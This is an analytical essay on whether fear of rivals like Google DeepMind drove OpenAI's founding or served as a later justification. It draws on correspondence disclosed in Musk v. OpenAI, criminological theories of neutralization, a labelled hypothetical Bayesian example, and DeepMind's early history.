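# What disclosed founder correspondence shows about the origins of AI race reasoning

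## The lawsuits, the people and the question

Founders of several leading AI companies have said that they are building AI, which they themselves call dangerous, because somebody less careful would otherwise build it first. The best-known case is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *All of Musk’s claims in lawsuit against OpenAI rejected in federal trial* (De Vynck, May 2026) repeats the usual account that OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a counterweight to Google, then the leader of the industry. That account doesn't settle whether fear of a rival led them to build, or whether they wanted to build anyway and cited the rival later, when they had to defend what they had done.

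For years, outsiders had to rely mostly on the founders' own accounts. Lawsuits have since put private emails, text messages and journal entries into the public record, some of them from the months when the founders were first committing money and people. Most of this material comes from one case, Musk v. OpenAI.

Race reasoning is the argument that one should build a dangerous technology because a worse or less careful rival will otherwise build it first. The technology is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. The founders used the term loosely. Musk told jurors that AI reaches this level when it becomes "as smart as any human", according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). The Associated Press story in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) described OpenAI's aim as a better-than-human AI.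 This looseness can make it unclear what a founder means when warning in an email that a competitor is close.

In criminology, a neutralization is a justification that lets people do what they would otherwise think wrong. A standard example is "Someone else would have done it," which is almost race reasoning in the past tense. The wording alone does not show whether a founder is using this argument as a reason or an excuse, but dates can help distinguish the two.

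### The people

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI and was its main early donor. He left in 2018 after a fight over who would control it, and in 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Sam Altman, another co-founder, is OpenAI's chief executive. Greg Brockman, also a co-founder, is its president, and his work journal is one of the more revealing sources. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led its scientific work, left in 2024 and started a company called Safe Superintelligence.

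Shivon Zilis advised OpenAI, later sat on its board, and worked for Musk as an executive at his company Neuralink. Messages passed through her, and the judge called her a "conduit between Musk and OpenAI" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). The order also allowed questions about her personal relationship with Musk because it bore on her credibility.

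Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2010. Larry Page co-founded Google and was its chief executive when it bought DeepMind in 2014. OpenAI's founders saw these two men as their rivals. Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, which he runs. The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), counted seven former OpenAI leaders among Anthropic's founders.

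Hardly anyone on this list is a disinterested witness. Musk and Altman have both said they wanted AGI to benefit everyone and not be controlled by any one person, and each man's side accuses the other man of trying to seize control, as ABC News reported from the trial. Both run companies that compete for the same customers and investors. The judge let OpenAI's lawyers question Musk about xAI because she considered his credibility and his possible financial incentives "directly at issue".

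### How the documents came out

Musk first sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew that suit in June and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. He mainly alleged that they had taken his money for a nonprofit and then turned the nonprofit into a business for their own gain. In November 2024 he added antitrust claims to the federal case, along with xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, as a defendant.

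The case produced so much correspondence partly because Musk had no contract. Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, on a March 2025 ruling, explained that no gift agreement recorded any restriction on Musk's donations. (Lovely put these at $44 million; OPB's figure is $38 million.) Musk therefore had to argue that what he and the other founders said and wrote to one another had created a charitable trust, a gift that the recipient may use only for an agreed purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called this a "toss-up" on the evidence she then had. She refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in the meantime, but she brought the trial forward. At a hearing on 7 January 2026, she said that a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk to keep OpenAI from becoming a for-profit (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says*,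 2026).

Both sides released founder correspondence before the trial. On 5 March 2024, five days after the first suit, OpenAI posted a handful of old emails. Its founders wanted to show that Musk had agreed by 2018 that OpenAI would probably need a for-profit arm and large investors. OpenAI's lawyers repeated this argument at the trial, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). In November 2024, Musk's side added a much larger set of emails among Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever to the public court file. OpenAI responded in December with a second post, a timeline that included more emails and texts.

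Later releases came through the court. During discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, the lawyers also took depositions, which are sworn interviews before trial. Parts of those depositions and of Brockman's journal became public over the winter of 2025–26, as the two sides argued about whether the case should reach a jury. The trial added more exhibits (documents presented to the court as evidence), including text messages between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta.

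People trying to win a case chose what went into the three releases of 2024, and the later releases came from files that both sides' lawyers had searched for useful evidence. Readers saw only part of the record, so their impressions depended on which release they read. Those who first read the story in March 2024 saw Musk as a man who had wanted a for-profit OpenAI for himself, while those who first read it through the journal saw Brockman privately weighing what the change would mean for him.

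### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in the last week of April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk testified for three days. Altman, Brockman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also testified, as did Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had briefly removed Altman in 2023. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to return all equity in the for-profit company to its nonprofit parent. He also sought damages, to be paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. Press estimates of the sum ranged from $79 billion to $150 billion.

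On 18 May the nine jurors found unanimously, after deliberating for less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory because Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment belong to equity, a branch of law in which the judge makes the final decision. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's finding as the court's own that day and dismissed the claims. She issued a written order to the same effect on 20 May. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quoted her as saying, "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding."

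The finding depended on the deadlines for suing. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. He filed in federal court in August 2024, so the cut-offs were August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. The cut-off for the third claim, that Microsoft had aided the breach, was November 2021, three years before Musk added Microsoft to the case. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) lists the same dates. Musk testified that he had grasped the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, and that suspecting a theft is different from suffering one. OpenAI's lawyers replied that someone so close to the company in its early years should have known much sooner, and the jurors sided with OpenAI.

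### What is still before the courts

Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. But a party can normally appeal only from a final judgment, and half of this case is unfinished. On 19 May his lawyers asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate final judgment on the dismissed claims, which federal Rule 54(b) permits if the judge finds "no just reason for delay". Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language law article that follows the docket to 10 August, reported that she had not entered one and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still mentioned only that Musk had said he would appeal. Headlines about xAI taking OpenAI to the Ninth Circuit concern a separate trade-secrets suit.

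If Musk does reach the appeals court, his prospects look poor. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge herself suggested an appeal would be difficult because when he learned enough to sue is a question of fact. The jury's verdict was advisory, which is unusual and adds some uncertainty. Shari Diamond, a Northwestern University law professor who studies juries, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that such a verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeal judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's findings, with the jury's agreement as informal support.

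The antitrust claims remain open. Musk and xAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft suppressed competition. They allege that OpenAI restricted its investors from backing rivals, licensed its technology exclusively to Microsoft, and got its computing power only from Microsoft. In an order of 10 June, Gonzalez Rogers doubted that these claims could succeed, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but she thought the existing briefs were too thin to justify dismissing the claims and asked for new briefs. On 1 July she appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, whom NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* identified as a retired federal judge from Alabama. If the talks fail, Proctor is to help her manage the antitrust claims. OpenAI has counterclaims for unfair competition and for interfering with its business prospects, which Musk and xAI formally denied on 10 August.

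A second antitrust suit is easy to confuse with this one. Musk's companies X Corp and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025 over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone. Apple left the case in September 2026 after a confidential settlement, and Infobae gives 15 March 2027 as the date of the trial against OpenAI.

### Why the verdict does not answer the question

Musk complained after the verdict that the judge and jury had ruled only on "a calendar technicality", which is a fair description of what the jurors decided. The verdict form first asked them whether the claim of breach of charitable trust came too late. If they answered yes, they were to skip the questions about whether OpenAI had broken any trust. The form treated the unjust enrichment claim the same way, and they answered yes for both claims. Metz and Rocha likewise reported in *OpenAI celebrates court win against Musk, but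 more challenges lie ahead* that the jury never considered the substance of Musk's claims. The verdict is therefore evidence about what Musk knew, or should have known, by 2021 and 2022, but not about why anybody founded OpenAI in 2015.

If Musk had sued in time, the jurors would have had to decide whether Altman and Brockman had made promises to a donor about the company's legal form and, if so, whether they had kept them. Neither claim required proof that the fear of Google was real. The jurors could have found for either side whether or not it was, so even a full verdict on the merits would have done little to settle that question.

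Gonzalez Rogers also largely kept the dangers of AI out of the trial, though race reasoning makes little sense without them. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers before the jurors arrived. Her pretrial order was a little more permissive. Musk's side wanted to call Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. She allowed his opinions that AI is a powerful technology, that it carries substantial risks, and that companies and governments have "very strong incentives" to pursue AGI despite those risks. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic, because it relied on other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction, which Russell did not adopt as his own. His opinion about incentives is the most relevant to this report, but it is a general claim about the industry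 and cannot show what motivated a few particular people in 2015.

OpenAI's lawyers used race reasoning in court, arguing that the restructuring had been necessary to compete in an expensive race against Google DeepMind, The Decoder reported. Altman testified that "part of the reason" for starting OpenAI was a belief that no one person should control AGI. Both accounts may well be true, but they were given after the fact, with a company valued at $852 billion at stake. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, raised a similar objection to Musk's account when he dismissed the whole lawsuit as an after-the-fact contrivance. The founders' dated emails and journal entries are better evidence because they were written before the founders had anything to defend.

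Two other lawsuits put relevant documents on the record. The US Justice Department's antitrust case over Google's search business brought out an internal Microsoft email about OpenAI, and Kadrey v. Meta, a copyright suit by authors, brought out messages among Meta's AI staff.

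## How to tell a founding motive from a later justification

Dates alone can't settle a founder's motive. Criminologists studying young offenders have argued since the 1950s that people can prepare an excuse before they act as well as afterward, so a fear of Google written down before the founding could still be an excuse rather than a reason.

### Does the excuse come before the act?

In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), Sykes and Matza tried to explain why teenagers break rules they accept. Many delinquents felt guilt or shame when caught, admired honest people, and distinguished between people they could rob and people they could not. Sykes and Matza therefore doubted a leading theory of the time, which held that delinquents lived by an inverted moral code in which stealing was right. They proposed that these teenagers get around their own consciences with justifications that resemble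 defenses in criminal law, such as necessity or self-defense, but are stretched further than a court would allow.

"Techniques of Neutralization" lists five ways a delinquent can justify what he does. He can deny responsibility (forces beyond his control pushed him into it), deny the injury (nobody really got hurt), deny the victim (he had it coming), condemn the people who condemn him, or appeal to a higher loyalty, such as loyalty to his friends. "Someone else would have done it" isn't on the list, but it combines elements of several of these. If AGI will be built anyway, the builder is hardly responsible for its arrival and adds little harm of his own. If the rival is also worse, the builder can feel that he is acting for everyone else's sake.

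Sykes and Matza argued that justifications, usually seen as something people think up afterward to protect themselves from blame, can also "precede deviant behavior and make deviant behavior possible". In their account, a teenager persuades himself that a car's owner can afford the loss, and then takes the car. They offered this as a hypothesis and called the research on it "scattered and fragmentary". They also conceded that many delinquents feel guilty anyway, and that some are so cut off from conventional society that they need no excuse.

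Travis Hirschi, a sociologist who explained delinquency by weak ties to family, school and other institutions, replied in 1969 that the belief may follow the act. A boy steals, has to live with having stolen, and only then decides that the owner could afford it. It was hard to test the two accounts with surveys, because a questionnaire that covers beliefs and past offenses on the same day cannot show which came first. In 1981 W. William Minor suggested that they could both be right, since an excuse made up after one offense can make the next one easier. Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes, who reviewed five decades of this research in 2005, thought neutralization was a poor explanation of why people start offending, because nobody can neutralize something he has not yet done, but a better explanation of why they continue or stop.

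Their objection is less persuasive for founders than for teenagers. Founding a laboratory takes months of planning, so founders have plenty of time to have qualms and answer them beforehand. But Minor's point still applies well to founders, because founding a company involves a series of decisions, such as the first donation, the first hires, a new legal form and a larger round of funding. A founder might invent an argument to excuse the first of these and then sincerely rely on it when making the next. Whether the fear came before or after therefore has to be checked separately for each decision.

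If Sykes and Matza are right, even a fear that clearly came first could have played two different roles. It may be why the founder wanted to build at all. Or he may have wanted to build out of curiosity or ambition, had doubts about the danger, and used the rival to overcome those doubts. In both cases the company would not exist without the fear, but only in the first is the fear his motive. An excuse he thought up afterward would not have affected his decision.

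None of this depends on whether the argument is true. Sykes and Matza set aside whether delinquents' excuses were valid because they cared about what the excuses did for the people making them. A founder could be right that Google would have built AGI anyway and still be using that fact to neutralize a doubt. Only a founder who thinks AI could do harm would need the argument for that purpose.

The sociologist C. Wright Mills raised a more general difficulty in 1940, when he described motives as vocabularies, or sets of acceptable reasons that people learn to offer in particular situations. "The differing reasons men give for their actions are not themselves without reasons," he wrote. *Anticipatory Accounts* (Murphy, 2004) describes this as cutting the commonsense link between the reasons people give and their state of mind before they acted. A founder might talk to an investor about the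 market, to a scientist about possible discoveries, and to a worried donor about Google, without lying to any of them. Murphy's title also points to a problem with relying on dates, since someone who expects criticism can prepare a justification before acting.

### Five tests for a dated record

Readers of the founders' correspondence therefore need more than dates, though dates are the natural place to start. They can find the first dated commitment of money, people or legal form and check whether the founder wrote about the rival before it. A fear that arose only after the commitment cannot have caused it, so a late first mention could be decisive if enough of the record survives that an earlier one would have turned up. An early mention is much weaker evidence, because it could reflect a motive, a neutralization (a justification formed before the act) or an idle worry.

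Mills's work suggests looking at the audience as well. Fear of a rival is stronger evidence of a founding motive in a private journal than in a message to a colleague, and stronger in either than in a blog post or a pitch to investors. But even private messages may not be candid. Much of the founders' early email went to Musk, a colleague and the main donor, who was openly worried about DeepMind. People who wanted his money had a reason to share that worry, or at least to mention it.

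The founders themselves had trouble judging motives from private talk. In an email of 20 September 2017 that OpenAI (2024) posted during the lawsuit, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk and Altman that they had kept quiet about several concerns for fear of losing them as partners. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, since his stated reasons had changed. Outsiders reading some of the emails years later should be cautious about inferring his motives when two people in the negotiation did not know what was driving him. Even a diary solves only part of the problem, because its writer may be trying to justify his actions to himself, as Sykes and Matza's delinquent most needs to do.

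Founders can tailor what they write to an audience more easily than what they do. If fear of a rival drives a project, the project should respond when the rival changes. Speeding up after a competitor's breakthrough is weak evidence of that fear, because any business might do it. Slowing down when the threat recedes is stronger evidence. A founder who builds only because a careless company is ahead should slow down if that company becomes careful, falls behind or leaves the field. If he finds a new rival each time and never slows down, the rivalry begins to look like a justification rather than a motive. He could answer that someone dangerous is always in the race. That may be true, but then almost nothing he does could count as evidence against his claim.

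One clue to whether fear of Google was a founding motive is whether the founder considered alternatives to starting a competing laboratory. He could have lobbied for regulation, paid for safety research, warned the public, or taken a job at Google and argued from the inside. Somebody looking mainly for protection would probably have compared these options, while somebody who already wanted to build would more likely have gone straight to hiring. A single line in an email dismissing the alternatives is weak evidence that anybody weighed them. If the emails don't mention them at all, the founders may still have discussed them in person.

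Finally, anyone can write that a rival is frightening, so it helps to know whether the writer gave up money, control, speed or credit because of that fear. The sacrifice also has to be one that fear explains better than ambition does. A researcher who takes a pay cut to join a small laboratory may be afraid of his old employer, or may want more say in what he works on. Offering to make a sacrifice is weaker evidence than making one. In the same September email, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they would give up equity and personal control to keep working with Musk, but he broke off the talks nine minutes later, so the offer was never tested. Even if they had followed through, the sacrifice would have been weak evidence of fear, because its purpose was to keep Musk as a partner.

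### How much an early email is worth

A founder's fear can predate his company without having caused him to start it. Suppose someone has wanted to build AGI since he was a student and follows the field closely. He reads that Google has bought a leading laboratory, sends a friend a worried email, and founds his own laboratory a few months later. His interest in AI could have produced both the fear and the laboratory, and he might have founded it at the same time even if Google had never bought anything. The fear caused the founding only if he would not have gone ahead without it, and he is unlikely to have written down what he would have done in that case.

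Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to see how much the email should count. The case is invented, and so are the numbers. Let F be the hypothesis that fear of the rival drove the decision, and suppose that a reader begins with even odds, so that P(F) = 0.5. Suppose that a founder whom fear drove had an 80% chance of leaving an early private email about the rival, and that a founder with some other motive had a 50% chance. The second figure is fairly high because people who want to build AI tend to watch the competition and worry about it whatever their motives are. Then:

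P(F | email) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 0.62

The email raises the reader's estimate only from 50% to about 62%. The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two chances, which here is 1.6 to 1. A skeptic who started at 20% would end at about 29%, so two honest readers could still disagree. The table applies the same calculation to other things the reader might have learned.

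| What the reader learns (invented case) | Chance if fear drove the decision | Chance if it did not | Probability that fear drove it, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is an early private email about the rival | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| There is no such email in a complete archive | 20% | 50% | 29% |
| No such email has surfaced, and half of any such emails stay hidden | 60% | 75% | 44% |
| The founder's lawyers looked at three occasions and produced at least one such email | 99% | 88% | 53% |
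| The founder made a costly sacrifice that fear would explain | 40% | 10% | 80% |

With these numbers, finding no such email in a complete archive would be stronger evidence than finding one. In that sense, order is more useful for ruling out fear as a motive than for proving it. But nobody outside the companies has a complete archive. If half of such emails never surface, for whatever reason, finding none lowers the probability only to 44%.

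Selective disclosure weakens the evidence most. The row about the lawyers assumes that the founder had three separate chances to write such an email, each with the same odds as before. If the lawyers can search all three and make public whatever helps them, they will probably find something whether or not fear drove the decision, so the email they produce raises the probability that it did to only 53%. If they had a larger archive to search, the email would barely raise that probability at all.

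A large sacrifice is the most informative item in the table because people with other motives seldom make one. Combined with the early email, it would bring the probability to about 86%, if the two are independent given the founder's actual motive. Items in real correspondence often aren't independent. For example, a second worried email to the same friend in the same week adds hardly any evidence to the first.

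The example also simplifies by assuming that fear either drove the decision or didn't. Real founders can have several motives at once, and some decisions would have gone the same way if any one motive had been missing.

### What the litigants chose to publish

The problem with the lawyers' search also arises in the real record. OpenAI titled its December 2024 post "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit" and arranged the emails under headings that argue for that claim. The timeline begins in November 2015, with Musk questioning the nonprofit structure. Its earliest email about a rival laboratory is one Musk wrote about DeepMind on 19 February 2016, ten weeks after OpenAI's public launch. But Altman had raised Google with Musk on 25 May 2015, almost six months before the timeline begins, in an email that is now in the court file. Anyone who applied the order test to the post alone would wrongly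 conclude that the fear came after the founding.

There is an innocent explanation for the post's starting date. The post was an argument about OpenAI's legal form, and such an argument can reasonably start in the month when the founders first discussed it. But selection bias usually arises this way. Documents chosen to address one question can mislead people who are asking another, even if nobody hid anything.

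The headings need checking against the emails too. According to one, Musk told the others in January 2018 that OpenAI was certain to fail unless it merged into Tesla. In the email printed below it, dated 31 January, he wrote that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure "relative to Google", and named two ways out, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, "Perhaps both simultaneously". He did call Tesla the only path the next morning, in an email that is missing from the post. So the heading is close to what he came to think, but it leaves out the comparison with Google, which matters most for race reasoning.

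Redactions also hide the end of Musk's email about DeepMind, most of what followed Brockman's three-step plan of July 2017 for turning OpenAI into a company, and several lines of Altman's progress report of December 2018. In an email of 26 December 2018, Musk wrote that "humanity's future is in the hands of" somebody whose name OpenAI removed. Readers can probably guess the name from the mention of DeepMind and Google just above it, but a guess about which rival a founder feared is a poor basis for a claim about his motives.

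The largest gap in the correspondence is what the founders never wrote down. Musk's whole reply to Altman's email of May 2015 was "Probably worth a conversation", and the next email between them in the published set, a month later, already describes a mission and a governing board. Whatever persuaded them in between, they discussed it somewhere else. They also kept later discussions of sensitive subjects out of email. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that an idea for getting exclusive access to advanced chips was "best to discuss on a call", and in December 2018 Altman told Musk that he "would prefer not to put either of those in email", meaning fundraising and hardware. Motives are often sensitive too, so the written record may well be thinnest where the founders spoke most frankly.

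### Two versions of the same emails

Some of the emails appear both in OpenAI's post and in a reader's compilation of the court releases and OpenAI's posts, and the two versions do not always match.

In OpenAI's version of the exchange of 20 September 2017, Sutskever sent his long email at 2:08 p.m. Musk's angry reply, his follow-up withdrawing the earlier offer, and Altman's message that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit are all marked 2:17 p.m. In the compiled version, Musk's follow-up came at 3:08 p.m. and Altman wrote at 9:17 the next morning. The compiled times look more plausible, because two people are unlikely to have sent three separate messages in one minute. The difference affects how we read Altman's message, since the compiled times give him a night to think before siding with the nonprofit, whereas OpenAI's version has him doing so as soon as Musk threatened to stop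 paying for anything else.

The wording also differs. In OpenAI's version, Sutskever and Brockman were considering their final commitment "(even the non-solicit agreement)", which makes that agreement, a promise not to poach staff, part of what they were about to sign. In the compiled version, they were considering the commitment "given the non-solicit agreement", as though the agreement were a circumstance they had to take into account. We would need the original email to know which version is right.

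The times agree for the emails of 31 January 2018, but OpenAI's version lacks the message that started the exchange. At 1:20 that afternoon Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who was then running Tesla's AI work, sent Musk charts of paper submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Google led with 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy warned that this was "an imperfect measure". Musk forwarded the email to OpenAI's founders 42 minutes later with his verdict of certain failure. Karpathy's message makes that verdict look at least partly like a reaction to a chart, whereas in OpenAI's version it looks like a considered judgment on OpenAI's position. OpenAI's version does include a reference to the missing email, in Brockman's reply, which mentions "the ICLR chart Andrej sent".

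Brockman's reply also listed six people he wanted on the board. OpenAI's December post and the compiled version both leave out their names, but the compiled version keeps a note that the last person ran the Partnership on AI, an industry group Brockman described as "originally created by Demis to steal OpenAI's thunder". This small remark is better evidence of Brockman's view of Hassabis than of the Partnership, but it is private evidence of rivalry that the December post omits.

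The versions differ on who wrote a 4 September 2017 text message about Musk's demand for 50 to 60 percent of the equity. OpenAI attributes it to Zilis, and the compiled version attributes it to Brockman. OpenAI is more likely to be right, because its post reproduces a conversation in which color marked the speakers, and a plain-text copy can easily lose the color. The attribution matters because Zilis was Musk's go-between and Brockman was negotiating against Musk.

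These discrepancies matter when an argument depends on hours, exact wording, or what each writer knew when he replied. For such arguments, the exhibits that the parties filed in court are safer than any copy. The discrepancies have little effect on arguments that depend on months or years, such as whether the founders worried about Google before December 2015.

More of Musk's email may come out through X Corp and xAI's separate Texas suit against Apple and OpenAI. According to HNGN's *Judge Denies xAI Bid to Block Access to Musk Emails* (2026), a magistrate judge agreed with OpenAI that the search for evidence could extend to Musk's Tesla and SpaceX accounts. Judge Mark Pittman upheld that order and refused to pause it, in a ruling reported on 2 June 2026. X Corp and xAI had argued that they did not control those accounts, but the court had evidence that Musk ran his businesses across company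 lines. For example, xAI's finance chief allegedly sent the company's financial updates to Musk's SpaceX address.

Pittman's ruling left open the deadline for producing the emails. The suit is about competition on the iPhone, so a search is more likely to turn up material about xAI than about OpenAI's origins.

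## DeepMind and Google, 2010 to 2015

DeepMind's founders started it in 2010, when few organizations were openly trying to build AGI. OpenAI's founders later treated it as the rival to beat. If curiosity and a wish to make AI safe were enough to start DeepMind, a founder with the same interests in 2015 might also have started a laboratory without a rival to fear.

### Why the founders started DeepMind

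Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind with Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, and Mustafa Suleyman. In August 2010 Hassabis gave a talk beside San Francisco Bay on different approaches to building AGI, according to Journal of Petroleum Technology's *DeepMind and Google*. He later described the company's mission as "Solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else", by which he meant mainly the unsolved problems of science. *Book Review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's recent biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, adds that Hassabis's heroes were Isaac Newton and Alan Turing and that few people talked about AI in such terms in 2010. These accounts describe scientific ambition and mention no competitor. But a mission statement is written partly for recruits and investors, and Mallaby wrote long after DeepMind had succeeded.

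Legg left better evidence because he discussed the dangers openly while DeepMind was still obscure. He answered written questions about AI risk in 2011, a year after the company's founding, which NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* dates to 2010. He gave even odds that human-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2028 and ranked AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He guessed that the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

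Legg expected AGI within a couple of decades, which is close to saying that somebody would build it anyway. But he didn't claim that other developers would be worse than DeepMind, which race reasoning also requires. He wrote that if mainstream researchers began to worry about AI, large companies or governments might "start to secretly panic" and set off an arms race, which he thought would probably be bad.

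Legg justified the work in another way. When the interviewer asked whether researchers should learn how to make AI safe before they tried to build AGI, he called this a chicken-and-egg problem. He argued that nobody could make a machine safe without knowing how it would work, so abstract analysis would remain shaky until researchers had a concrete understanding of AGI. That may be right, but it is also a convenient view for someone who has just co-founded an AGI company. A critic could answer that researchers can study possible designs, and check whether they are safe, without trying to build one. A founder could ease their conscience with Legg's argument as well as with the argument about a worse rival, so a founder who does not use race reasoning may still have a neutralization.

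That interview came after the founding, so it can't establish what Legg thought beforehand. In Despres's undated *Interview with Shane Legg*, Legg lists "the safety of advanced artificial intelligence" among his current interests, next to cognitive bias in financial markets. The finance interest fits a research post he held at the University of Lugano before DeepMind, so the interview, and his worry about safety, probably came before the company.

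Peter Thiel's investment also suggests that DeepMind had little competition at first. *Book review*, another reader's summary of Mallaby's biography, says that Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, invested in DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anybody else believed in the idea. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because he thought AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre description of AI in 2012, and it does seem so now. Still, Thiel's change of mind suggests that competitors could have emerged between DeepMind's founding and its sale, so the founders may have had several rivals in mind by 2014 even if they had none in 2010.

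Outsiders also described DeepMind's ambition. In 2012 Larry Wasserman, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, wrote that the startup was "trying to build a system that thinks", a remark Slashdot recalled when Google bought the company. By then DeepMind had about 75 employees. Its one-page website described general-purpose learning algorithms for simulations, e-commerce and games, which told the public much less than Legg had told his interviewer.

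### Why silence about rivals proves little

The disclosed correspondence includes none of DeepMind's internal email. The lawyers in Musk v. OpenAI had little reason to look for what DeepMind's three founders wrote to one another in London in 2010. Messages from DeepMind became public mainly when a litigant had received them.

The invented odds used earlier (an 80% chance of a worried email if fear drove the founder, 50% if it didn't) show how little this silence is worth. If only one in twenty such emails would ever surface, then:

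P(F | nothing surfaces) = 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.975) ≈ 0.496

Far more OpenAI email about Google has been disclosed than email from DeepMind, but that difference doesn't show that OpenAI worried about rivals and DeepMind didn't. A reader who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that DeepMind did should still put it at about 50%.

A better reason to doubt that race reasoning drove DeepMind's founding is that there were few plausible rivals in 2010. Google had the money and the engineers, but DeepMind's founders later sold the company to Google, which would be strange if they had started it to keep AGI out of Google's hands. They could still have wanted to build AGI before some careless developer eventually appeared, and Legg's forecast is compatible with that. But ambition and concern about safety explain the founding well enough without that motive.

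### The sale and its conditions

Google confirmed its purchase of DeepMind on Sunday, 26 January 2014. That day, *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) relayed a report from the technology news site Re/code, which put the price at $400 million and called the deal largely a way to acquire talent. Re/code's unnamed sources said that Larry Page had led the deal himself. The next day a Google spokeswoman confirmed the acquisition to the news agency AFP but declined to say more (AFP, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, 2014). Other reports put the price as high as $500 million.

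Journalists at the time didn't describe the sale as a move in a race for AGI. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* counted it as Google's ninth robotics-related purchase in little more than a year and asked whether a robot revolution was coming. In his 2024 lawsuit, Musk wrote that DeepMind had "immediately catapulted" Google to the front of the race for AGI. He knew both Hassabis and Page and may have understood the purchase better than the reporters did, but he wrote this ten years after the sale.

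Hassabis seems to have sold DeepMind because he needed money. According to *Book review*'s summary of *The Infinity Machine*, DeepMind was running into uncomfortable funding limits, and Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google but tired of raising money. He gave up a good deal of control to get on with the science, and the wish to build explains that sacrifice better than fear of a competitor does. The rivalry in the sale was between Google and Facebook, which had also wanted to buy DeepMind.

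The founders appear to have worried about what their buyer might do. On the day of the announcement, Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported that Google had agreed to set up a board to oversee the use of the technology. Popular Science, in *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*, repeated that the board was a condition of the deal and said it had "No idea" what that meant in practice. If the reports were right, DeepMind's founders asked for limits on the company that was about to own their work, which is good evidence from the time that they took the dangers seriously. Their response also differed from race reasoning, because they tried to restrain the powerful company from the inside rather than outrun it.

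It is unclear how much the condition achieved. According to The Guardian, DeepMind repeatedly refused to say who sat on the board or what it discussed. The newspaper asked several times and got one answer on the record, from Hassabis in January 2016, two years after the sale, at a press conference on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he said, adding that the board was internal and its discussions confidential. The Verge Today relayed a much stronger claim that The Economist made in 2019, that the board would own any AGI DeepMind created. That would have been an extraordinary concession from Google, which was paying hundreds of millions of dollars for the company. But the report is secondhand and dates from five years after the sale, and the public has had no way to check it against the terms.

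### Musk's attempt to stop the sale

*Complaint* (Musk, 2024), the filing that opened Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, describes in detail how he tried to keep DeepMind away from Google. The account starts in 2012 at SpaceX's factory in Hawthorne, California, where Musk and Hassabis discussed the greatest threats to society. Hassabis, whom Musk would later fear most, stressed the dangers of AI, and by Musk's account this contributed to his growing worry about it.

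At the end of 2013 Musk heard that Google was planning to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, another PayPal co-founder, tried to raise the money to buy it themselves. They made a last attempt in an hour-long call with Hassabis. Musk told him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", but Hassabis sold the company to Google.

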